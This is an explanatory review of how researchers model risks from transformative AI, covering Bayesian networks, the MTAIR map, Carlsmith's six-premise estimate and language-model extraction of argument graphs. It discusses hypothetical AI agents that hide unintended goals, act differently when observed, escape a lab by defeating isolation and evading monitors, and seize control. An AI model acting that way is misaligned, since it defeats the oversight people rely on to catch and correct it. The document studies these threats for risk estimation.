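# Expert elicitation and automated reasoning in modelling risks from transformative AI

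## What a model of AI risk contains, and why it rests on judgement

A risk model is an explicit set of linked events or claims that leads from a cause to a harm, with or without numbers. Engineers use such models for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and actuaries use them for floods. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have begun to build them for advanced artificial intelligence. The worst harms they consider have not happened, so they have few past events to use as data. They have to rely on arguments and expert opinion, first to decide the model's structure and then to estimate its probabilities.

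Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue for doing both together. Researchers who estimate without a scenario tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to measure, and decision-makers need estimates to compare one danger with another. A high score on a test of hacking skill is therefore not an estimate of risk. It describes one source of danger, and the model must also cover who would use the skill, against which target, and how well that target can defend itself.

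### Transformative AI and the harms people model

The phrase "transformative AI" sets the scale of the subject. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was giving background to a plan by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, to make AI risk a major priority that year. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which any of three developments would qualify:

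- AI that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages;
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

"Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system that sped up science enormously but was poor at everything else could still count as transformative.

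Even so, the comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to make precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared several definitions and concluded that it is far from obvious what change on that scale would amount to in practice. "Transformative AI arrives by 2040" works as an element of a model only if two people looking at the world in 2040 would agree on whether it had happened. The modeller therefore has to pick one criterion, and the probability of meeting it may be a poor guide to the probability of meeting the others.

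*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Risk modellers have mostly worked on malicious use, which they usually call misuse. In these cases, a person or group uses AI to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it.

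Risk modelling is much further along for cyber misuse than for loss of control. Security researchers had catalogued the steps of a cyberattack long before language models existed, and they have at least some incident data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no comparable catalogue for loss of control and points out that without historical analogues it is difficult even to list the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, named the lack of detailed threat modelling and of uncertainty estimates as key gaps in knowledge about loss of control. Most of the quantified models so far concern cyber misuse, while figures for loss of control still come mainly from individuals reasoning on their own.

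### Why past frequencies cannot supply the numbers

Probabilistic risk assessment was developed for machines. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. That approach suits a reactor because engineers can say in advance what its parts are and how they may fail.

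AI developers are in a weaker position. They use an automatic procedure to fit an AI model's billions of internal parameters to data, so, as Touzet and colleagues stress, they have no blueprint for predicting how the system will behave in new settings. Nor can anyone check a forecast of AI catastrophe against past ones, as an actuary can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the events that would validate an AI risk model defeats the purpose of building it.

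Data on smaller incidents are of limited help in estimating the risk. The public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in finding or exploiting them. Estimating what AI adds requires a baseline of attacks carried out without it, and that baseline is getting harder to observe as attackers adopt AI. Attackers also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign, in which the first hundred failed attempts shape the next one. Treating the attempts as independent, like coin tosses, would understate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

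Laboratory tests, the other obvious source of data, are good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how often someone will use it or with what result. Experts use their judgement to get from the test results to a probability. They still need data, because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, experts struggle to give an informed answer without any to start from.

### Probability as a degree of belief

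Risk modellers treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes a claim, given what that person knows. Under the other common interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency, and most questions about transformative AI would have no probability. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. Neither figure is based on a series of earlier cases, but both have a clear meaning as degrees of belief. Giving both figures also let him express how unsure he was about the right probability, which he could not have done with one number.

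Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. A claim and its denial must add up to one, so a person who gives 30% to a claim owes 70% to its denial. Evidence changes beliefs in a regular way too, and the idea that carries this is conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A once one takes B to be true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

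A conditional probability can change when its two events are swapped. The probability that a test raises an alarm when a system is dangerous may be high, while the probability that the system is dangerous when the test raises an alarm is much lower, because harmless systems also set off alarms.

Much of AI risk modelling consists of replacing an unconditional question ("how likely is a catastrophe?") with a conditional one ("how likely is it if developers release a system whose goals they misjudged?"). *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating such models, recommends the conditional form because people can then argue about the premises rather than the conclusion.

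### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network organises many conditional probabilities in a graph. Its nodes stand for claims, events or quantities. An arrow runs from one node, the parent, to another that depends directly on it, and the arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A root node has no parents and needs only a plain probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to help decide when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. One of its illustrative nodes is the quality of the malicious code an AI system writes, with "expert-level" as a possible state.

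The mathematics behind the graph is short. For any set of variables in any order, the probability of a full combination of values equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. This holds without any assumption about the world. In a Bayesian network the modeller conditions each node on its parents alone:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

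The saving comes from the arrows the modeller leaves out. Each omission is a substantive claim that one thing does not directly influence another.

Suppose, for example, that a company tests a new AI system before releasing it. The first node is whether the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second is whether the safety tests produce a warning, and the third is whether the system causes serious harm after release. Arrows run from misalignment to both the warning and the harm. The nodes and numbers in this example are invented.

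| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| System is misaligned | none (root node) | 0.20 |
| Tests produce a warning | misaligned | 0.80 |
| Tests produce a warning | not misaligned | 0.20 |
| Serious harm | misaligned | 0.25 |
| Serious harm | not misaligned | 0.01 |

By the formula, the probability that all three events happen is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.04. The probability of harm, before anyone has run the tests, is the sum over the two ways in which harm can come about:

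P(harm) = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.058

Now the tests produce a warning. The probability of a warning from a misaligned system is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The probability of a false alarm, from a system that is not misaligned, is 0.80 × 0.20, which is also 0.16. Half of all warnings come from misaligned systems, then, and belief in misalignment should rise from 20% to 50%. The harm follows:

P(harm | warning) = 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.13

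One observation has more than doubled the estimate, from 5.8% (the prior) to 13% (the posterior). If the tests had produced no warning, the probability of misalignment would have dropped to about 6% and the probability of harm to about 2.4%.

The model has no arrow from the warning to the harm, so the warning is only a symptom and nobody acts on it. A real company might repair the system or hold it back. Suppose it does, and that this lowers the probability that a misaligned system causes harm after a warning from 0.25 to 0.05. The probability of harm after a warning then falls from 13% to 3%, and the probability of harm before testing falls from 5.8% to about 2.6%. The numbers in the original table are unchanged, but harm now has two parents, so its table has four rows instead of two.

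The main practical limit on the method is that the number of probabilities a node needs doubles with each yes/no parent. A yes/no node needs one probability for each combination of its parents' states, since the probability of "no" follows by subtraction. With n yes/no parents it needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so ten parents require 1,024. If each of the ten has three states, the node needs 59,049, too many for a panel of experts to estimate. Modellers can reduce the number by grouping the parents under intermediate nodes. Splitting ten yes/no parents into two groups of five, each feeding one yes/no intermediate node, requires 32 probabilities for each intermediate node and 4 for the final node, or 68 in total. This adds the assumption that each group affects the outcome only through its intermediate node.

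The ban on loops also makes feedback harder to model. Attackers change tactics when defenders improve, and defenders respond in turn, but a standard network cannot contain an arrow from defence to attack and another straight back. The modeller can give each period its own copy of the nodes, so that this month's defence affects next month's attack, but must then estimate many more probabilities.

### Three jobs, and what they buy

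Making the example took three kinds of work. Someone chose three nodes and two arrows, someone assigned five probabilities, and someone did the arithmetic and should then have checked whether the answer could be trusted. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on cyber thresholds, separate choosing the structure from assigning the values. It also helps to treat calculating and checking as a third step, because the three steps require different skills and go wrong in different ways.

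Researchers decide the structure of a risk model through reading and argument. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), for example, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. Where data run out, the numbers come from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. In the Delphi method, for instance, experts answer anonymously in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Software then calculates the results in moments, even if the model's graph has the wrong arrows. Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work, and a language model that helps with one part may be of no use for another.

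Compared with a well-argued essay, a model mainly gives people a better way to disagree. Suppose a colleague accepts everything in the example except the rate of false alarms, which she puts at 5% instead of 20%. Before the tests, both analysts put the chance of serious harm at 5.8%, because the false-alarm rate doesn't affect that figure. After a warning, she puts it at 20% and the first analyst at 13%. If the company's rule is to cancel any release with more than a 15% chance of serious harm, the false-alarm rate is what people in this field call a crux, a disputed claim on which someone's conclusion depends. The analysts could settle their disagreement about that rate by running the tests on systems known to be safe, whereas two essays, one alarmed and one fairly calm, would be much harder to reconcile.

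A model's conclusions also come with explicit conditions. From "13% if the tests produce a warning and nobody acts on it", a reader can see when to stop relying on the number, which isn't possible with "the risk is substantial". Some of this benefit comes before the model has any numbers, as Jackson and colleagues note in the workshop paper, because building it already brings assumptions into the open and exposes gaps in the evidence. The main worry is false precision, because a figure such as 13% looks like a measurement even when it depends on five guesses.

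## Drawing the structure of a risk argument by hand

Before anyone can put a probability on an argument, someone has to decide which claims to include in the model and how they affect each other. Arguments about catastrophe from advanced AI are mostly found in books, papers, blog posts and long comment threads, and they often reach the same conclusion from different premises. Two pieces of work in 2021 made the structure of these arguments explicit. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped much of the debate with almost no numbers. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote out a single argument in six premises and gave a probability for each.

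### The diagram that came before MTAIR

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps disputed hypotheses about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseer intends, to help researchers find out exactly where they disagree. Each hypothesis has a box, and arrows show which hypotheses, arguments, research approaches and catastrophe scenarios favour or disfavour one another. The map leaves out premises that people in the field mostly shared, such as the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal.

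The hypotheses are written as questions in the notes to the diagram. Will the first artificial general intelligence behave like a single goal-directed agent? Can the machine-learning methods of the time be scaled up to human-level ability without changing their basic assumptions? Would a catastrophic failure be almost impossible to see coming? A reader who answers differently from the authors can follow the arrows to see which of their other views would have to change.

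The comments under the post show how much judgement goes into drawing an arrow. One reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans losing out economically. The author who replied had drawn it a few months earlier and was no longer certain why. The reader had also suggested a different arrow, which the author thought showed a real link, but one too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In 2021, another reader noticed that no arrow led from "machine learning scales to general intelligence" to "many powerful AIs", although the connection seemed obvious.

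That second reader had begun to rebuild the diagram in software for Bayesian networks, where omitting an arrow between two variables means assuming that they are conditionally independent. An author may leave weak links out of a diagram to make it easier to read. Anyone who then adds probabilities to it takes on independence assumptions that nobody has defended.

Cottier and Shah also limited their scope to accidents with advanced AI. They left out misuse, when such AI might arrive, and non-technical questions such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. One of them agreed in the comments that this last question was a crux worth adding.

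### The MTAIR map

Cottier later joined a larger team that set out to extend the diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presented the team's preliminary results in a series of eight forum posts. David Manheim, whose forum handle is Davidmanheim, led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and members from elsewhere worked as volunteers.

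The structure came largely from reading. Individual members or small groups took one part of the debate, reviewed the literature on it, drew a draft and asked outside researchers for criticism. Eth worked on fitting the parts together. The team also consulted experts by publishing the posts and asking readers to point out missing cruxes and items that were too obvious to count as cruxes.

The map consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows. The inputs are analogies (for instance with human evolution), general beliefs about intelligence, progress in hardware and neuroscience, and the race between developers. These feed a module on the possible paths to "high-level machine intelligence", which the team could define more precisely than transformative AI and treated as its precursor and likely cause. A module on takeoff covers how fast capabilities grow and whether they grow in a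 jump. A module on learned optimisation covers the possibility that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended.

The map has separate nodes for safety research, which can help in two ways. Researchers may align a system before anyone relies on it, or build it so that people can keep correcting it as they go. The final modules cover two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, which the team labelled "loss of control", things go wrong gradually and nobody has to seize power.

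One path through the map starts with the disputed claim that advanced AI will act as an agent. This affects whether such a system would try to modify itself or design a successor. People also dispute whether either is feasible. Both questions affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe. People disagree about each node, and they may also disagree about whether the arrows between them belong there.

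In the MTAIR map, an arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's estimate of B. It only sometimes means that A causes B. For example, facts about human evolution may change a person's view of how hard intelligence is to build, but they do not cause anything in an AI laboratory. This is a reasonable way to map arguments, since much of the debate proceeds by analogy, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to use the map to choose an action. A sounding alarm is evidence of a fire, but switching off the alarm does not put out the fire. To calculate what a safety programme would achieve, the modeller needs causal arrows along the whole route from the programme to the outcome.

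The team built the map in Analytica, commercial software for decision models. Analytica displays a model as an influence diagram, a graph that can include decisions and the value of outcomes as well as uncertain events. This suited the team because they eventually wanted to ask, for example, how the benefit of funding one line of safety research would change if hardware progressed faster. They also chose Analytica partly because they were familiar with it and there were few good alternatives.

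The team decided against a strict Bayesian network partly because experts would have had to fill in large conditional probability tables. In Analytica, the modeller can write a formula instead, so that spending on computing, for example, is the price of computing multiplied by the amount bought. Nodes can hold continuous quantities, and one node can hold different values for different schools of thought. The team also wanted to leave parts of the model undefined until later, and worried that they would have to redo large parts of a Bayesian network if an assumption of conditional independence turned out to be wrong.

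In exchange, they gave up much of the ability to reason backwards from evidence, for instance from a test warning to the probability of misalignment. Analytica cannot do this unless the modeller explicitly builds in that direction of inference. The trade looks sensible for a project meant mainly to map disagreements and run scenarios forward, but it would be a poor one for a model that had to be updated with new test results every month.

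*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the 2022 summary report, contains the qualitative model and a first software version that can accept probabilities. The team had not yet finished its planned second stage, which was to fill the nodes with values from experts and calculate the chance of each catastrophe, although a worked calculation in Analytica followed in 2023. MTAIR is therefore good evidence that a team can organise a sprawling debate by hand, but it offers much less evidence about whether a model of that size can produce a trustworthy probability.

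### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a single argument to estimate the probability that systems he calls APS will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. APS systems have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models are accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

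The probability of each premise in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the product of the probabilities down to each row.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
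| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for his estimates are as informative as the estimates. He gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems before release, and because companies would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they deployed a doubtful system. He gave premise 4 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that someone will be tempted to use. He left 35% for its being false, mainly because smaller accidents might prompt a response in time.

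He treated the result as unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10%. The revised report still has the original six figures in its table of reasoning, so a reader can't tell which premise he revised.

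Carlsmith also tried the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The 35% replaces the 40% he gave premise 3, because the 40% assumed strong incentives and the shorter version doesn't. He never stated the chance of premise 3 without strong incentives, but if strong incentives have an 80% chance, it must be 15%, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. Rewriting an argument at a different level of detail is a quick consistency check, though Carlsmith doubted that it did much to remove bias, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

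Unlike MTAIR's model, Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six yes/no claims. A full description of how six such claims could turn out would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needs only six because he estimates the probability of each claim only for the case where all the earlier ones are true. This doesn't assume that the claims are independent. Multiplying the six gives the probability that every claim is true, but catastrophe could also happen if one were false. For example, a laboratory might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore described his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and said he would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases.

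A network represents such alternatives as several routes to the same outcome, and it lets one fact affect several claims. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 4 include the possibility that people respond well to early accidents, and his doubts about premise 5 include the possibility that the world "gets its act together" after a large one. A reader who becomes more hopeful about how governments would respond has to remember to change both probabilities. In a network, the quality of the response could be a single node with an arrow to each claim.

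A critic can use the chain within minutes. Someone who accepts everything except premise 1, and puts that at 95%, gets 7.5% instead of 5%. MTAIR's map contains many more relevant considerations, but in 2022 it gave no overall probability to dispute. Critics have disputed Carlsmith's structure as well as his numbers. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises are framed around avoiding catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may pull estimates down. Carlsmith, in a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, accepted a related worry about multi-stage arguments but replied that not splitting a claim into stages can hide how many conditions it contains.

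### Trees, scenario chains and threshold networks

Safety engineers had ways of diagramming risk, such as the fault tree, long before the debate about transformative AI. The analyst starts with one undesired event and works backwards to find the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause an event, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause it alone.

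Suppose the undesired event is that a misaligned AI agent copies itself out of the laboratory testing it. The numbers are invented. This happens if the isolation of its computer fails, with probability 0.10, and the monitoring software misses the escape, with probability 0.20. It also happens if an employee gives the agent outside access by mistake, with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the AND gate gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. But an agent clever enough to defeat the isolation is probably also good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses 60% of such escapes, the total rises to about 7%. Engineers developed the method for pumps and valves, whose failures usually don't depend on intelligence, so the independence assumption needs more scrutiny for AI than for a power station.

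An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. If the initiating event is the copy's escape, the analyst might first ask whether the company notices within a day (probability 0.7), and then whether it manages to shut the copy down (perhaps 0.9 if it has noticed and 0.1 if it hasn't). The probability that the copy is still running is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. An analyst can combine the two kinds of tree, using a fault tree for how the escape happens and an event tree for what follows.

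*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied this tradition to AI years before MTAIR. It combines fault trees with influence diagrams to show how self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe, and it covers both the AI and the people building it. Its aims included identifying early events worth monitoring and interventions that might prevent the catastrophe.

For misuse, modellers now more often begin with a scenario that has an actor, a target, a series of steps and a harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, generate their scenarios by combining lists of actors, targets and attack types. In cyber offence, their example lists yield 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and choose from the rest with an eye to past incidents and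 to the ways AI might help. For each surviving scenario the basic calculation is:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

If 40 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, and each attempt has three steps that succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the expected number of successes is 10 a year from 200 attempts. At $2 million per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the second probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected damage triples to $60 million. Separating the factors shows that more of this increase comes from the number of attempts than from skill, which would matter to someone deciding what to defend against.

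Murray and colleagues want the method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it in cyber offence. They note that comparing risk with and without AI works differently for loss of control, because the scenario doesn't exist without AI and so there is no baseline. The modeller also has no criminal group to treat as the actor and no long record of attempts.

A fourth kind of structure serves a regulator or company that has already decided how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with a proposal to build Bayesian networks around cyber risk thresholds. The nodes in such a network represent conditions that together determine whether the risk has crossed the threshold, including defences as well as AI capabilities. The network doesn't trace one attack from start to finish. Crossing the threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

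| Structure | Where the modeller starts | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Map of cruxes | A debate | On which claims do informed people disagree, and what follows from each answer? |
| Chain of premises | One conclusion | How probable is this argument, and which premise does a critic reject? |
| Fault tree | One harmful event | Which combinations of failures could cause it? |
| Event tree | One initiating event | What could happen next, and which safeguard matters most? |
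| Scenario chain | An actor, a target and a method | How much harm should people expect in a year, and how much does AI add? |
| Threshold network | A limit on tolerable risk | Has the risk crossed the limit? |

These pairings are rough. At the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper, the experts reached no consensus on which structure fits which class of AI risk, though they expected the field to need several models. A model that is precise near a threshold may be poor at comparing safeguards. Two groups that model the same danger with different structures may also struggle to compare their answers. For loss of control, a map or a chain seems the better choice at present, because a scenario chain requires counts that nobody has.

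### How finely to split a step

After choosing a form, a modeller must decide how much detail to draw. Splitting a broad claim into smaller ones makes each easier to estimate, shows which step is the bottleneck, and can produce steps narrow enough to match a particular test of AI ability. Murray and colleagues weigh these gains against a loss of accuracy. An expert who estimates directly whether a nation-state will gain access to a network draws on knowledge of how such attempts usually turn out, including by routes the expert could not list. A breakdown into steps could miss those routes.

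Splitting an estimate into separate routes can make it too low. In an invented example, records suggest that 30% of attempts to enter a certain type of network succeed. A modeller replaces this figure with two routes, deceptive emails at 15% and stolen passwords at 8%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85 × 0.92, or about 22%. The missing eight points come from routes that the modeller didn't think of. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms when they estimate the small steps, and the combined estimate may then not match any possible attack.

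Murray and colleagues first divide risk into frequency, probability of success and impact. They then split the probability most finely, working backwards much as one does in a fault tree, and follow five rules:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model has captured the different ways in which AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths.
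- Leave out anything that would help the attacker but isn't necessary for success.
- Leave out a step that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.
- Stop splitting when choosing particular sub-steps would add more error than letting experts consider every route at once.

The second rule keeps the scenario a simple chain. If an attacker who fails to steal a password would try bribery instead, the modeller needs a branching tree or a broader step that covers both. The rule may be too restrictive for loss-of-control scenarios, where a capable AI system might change its plan after every setback.

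The fourth rule is to avoid double counting. Suppose security software stops 30% of malicious programs, and a model has one step for delivering the program undetected and another for running it undetected. If both estimates include the same security software, the model multiplies 0.7 by 0.7 and gets 0.49, when the right figure is 0.7. Double counting also happens when several people draw different parts of one map. Analytica addresses this with aliases, which are copies of a node that link back to the original, so one claim can appear in two modules without being treated as two. The MTAIR team still found overlap hard to remove.

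More steps also mean more relations between steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have forty-five. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably good at hiding it too. Assuming independence can cause a large error. Two steps that each have a probability of 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.25 if they are independent and 0.5 if they always succeed or fail together.

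Drawing the structure doesn't help if two experts understand a node differently. An event passes what decision analysts call the clarity test if someone with a complete record of the future could say, without further judgement, whether it happened. Carlsmith's premise 4 comes close to passing because it sets a damage threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, at about $160 billion. Premise 2 would fail because "strong incentives" has no agreed measure. He conceded that his premises were too imprecise for real forecasting, but warned that very exact versions can artificially narrow the range of scenarios that count.

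Murray and colleagues give a good example of a useful definition. When they ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system "can" solve, they mean that the system solves it more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Without this definition, one expert might picture a system that succeeded once in a demonstration and another a system that never fails.

### One passage, from prose to graph

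Researchers have begun to use language models to extract such graphs, but the choices involved are easiest to see when a person makes them. The following invented passage condenses an argument common in writing about AI takeover.

> Companies will probably deploy AI agents they do not fully understand, because their rivals are doing the same. Some of those agents will have goals their makers never intended, and an agent like that has a reason to hide its goals until it is hard to stop. Small failures might warn us in time, but companies may also conclude from every failure that ends without disaster that failures are cheap to fix. If nobody acts on the warnings, the agents could gain so much control over money and computers that people cannot take it back.

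The modeller first marks every claim that could turn out true or false. There are eight: rivalry between companies, deployment, unintended goals, concealment, warnings, complacency, an effective response and takeover. Words such as "probably", "some", "might" and "could" are rough hints about probabilities, so the modeller sets them aside for whoever will supply the numbers instead of making them nodes.

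The connecting words then suggest arrows. "Because" gives an arrow from rivalry to deployment. "Some of those agents" connects deployment with unintended goals, and the phrase about having a reason to hide gives an arrow from unintended goals to concealment. Concealment makes a warning less likely, so there is an arrow from concealment to warnings. Unintended goals also need an arrow to warnings, because they cause the failures. Warnings lead to a response, and the last sentence gives an arrow from the response to takeover.

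In the passage, complacency matters only because it weakens the response to a warning. An expert asked how likely companies are to act on a warning will already take complacency into account, perhaps drawing on the history of other industries, so the modeller includes it in the response node rather than giving it a separate node. This leaves seven nodes, and each needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. All the definitions below refer to the period up to the end of 2040.

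| Node | Definition | Parents | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Two or more companies sell comparable AI agents | none | 1 |
| Deployment | A company lets agents spend money or run computers unsupervised, although its tests cannot predict their behaviour in new settings | Rivalry | 2 |
| Unintended goals | At least one of these agents persistently pursues an aim its developer did not intend | Deployment | 1 |
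| Concealment | Such an agent behaves differently when it is likely to be under observation | Unintended goals | 1 |
| Warning | A harmful act by such an agent becomes public | Unintended goals, Concealment | 2 |
| Response | Developers withdraw or repair agents of that type within a year of the warning | Warning, Rivalry | 2 |
| Takeover | Agents with unintended goals hold money or computers that no government can recover | Unintended goals, Concealment, Response | 4 |

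Without the definitions, the seven tables would need 23 probabilities. The definitions reduce this to 13 by making several entries zero. For example, an agent that was never deployed cannot be a deployed agent with unintended goals, and nobody can respond to a warning that was never given.

The table's arrow from unintended goals to takeover holds by definition, because only takeovers by agents with such goals count. The arrow from concealment to takeover comes from the phrase "until it is hard to stop", because a hidden agent has time to gather resources. Concealment also raises the risk of takeover indirectly, by preventing warnings, so an expert could count its effect twice. The question put to the expert therefore has to specify whether a response took place, so that the direct arrow covers only the time the agent gained to gather resources.

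The passage mentions rivals only to explain deployment, so it gives no basis for the arrow from rivalry to response. But a company that fears losing customers may also be slow to withdraw a faulty product, and leaving out the arrow would imply that rivalry makes no difference once a warning is public. The modeller therefore adds the arrow and records it as an addition, so that the passage's author can object.

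The passage also implies a feedback loop. Companies that learn failures are cheap to fix will probably deploy more agents, which leads to more failures, more warnings and more lessons of the same sort. Drawing this loop would take a separate copy of the graph for each year. The modeller here keeps one copy, so the graph leaves out the possibility that people grow steadily more careless.

Another careful reader might draw a different graph from the same words. "Some of those agents will have goals their makers never intended" could mean that poor understanding causes the unintended goals, or merely that some of the agents companies deploy will have them. Under the causal reading, research into how AI systems work would reduce the chance of unintended goals. Under the other reading, that research might only help people notice them, and the modeller would need a separate node for how well companies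 understand their agents, with an arrow to warnings. The modeller therefore has to ask the author or draw both graphs.

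## Extracting risk arguments from texts with language models

The seven-node graph above came from one careful reading of four sentences. There are hundreds of arguments about AI risk, often dozens of pages long, and no team will read all of them that carefully. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models for this work. The goal is a program that turns each of many documents into a graph in a common format, so that a computer can compare the graphs, merge them and calculate with them.

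"Automated reasoning" can mean three operations here. In extraction, a language model turns a text into a graph of its claims, and it can misread a sentence just as a person can. Formal checking tests whether a graph or an argument obeys fixed rules, for example that the arrows form no loop or that the conclusion follows from the premises. Probabilistic inference calculates the probability of one node from the numbers attached to the others, as in the earlier example where a test warning raised the estimate of harm from 5.8% to 13%. Ordinary software does the checking and the inference on whatever graph it receives, so it will calculate a precise answer even if the language model has misread a claim.

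### From a paper to a Bayesian network

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to do what the MTAIR team did by hand. AMTAIR works in stages so that a person can inspect each stage's output before the next begins.

In the first stage, software strips the layout from a PDF or web page, records the author, date and citations, and keeps the passages that contain arguments while dropping material such as acknowledgements and literature reviews. Even this filtering requires judgement, since authors sometimes put a crucial assumption in a footnote.

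A language model then extracts the structure. Meyer recounts in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that his first attempt got half the nodes subtly wrong, pointed several arrows backwards, gave probabilities with no visible connection to the text, and produced a different graph on a second run. He therefore split the job into one request for the structure and another for the probabilities.

The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. When Meyer just told the model to extract the argument as a directed graph, it returned anything from flowcharts to musings on the nature of arguments. A more detailed prompt led it to invent nodes that made the argument look complete. In the version he kept, Meyer explains the project's purpose and asks for the author's causal picture, even where the model might disagree with it. He also tells the model to list the variables, find what influences each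 one, write out the graph, and check it, in that order.

The model writes the graph in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for argument maps that Christian Voigt developed. In standard ArgDown, an indented line with a plus sign supports the claim above it, and a line with a minus sign opposes it. Meyer changed the meaning so that an indented line is a cause of the line above. The example from the first section, in which a misaligned system may set off a test warning and may cause harm, would look like this:

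```
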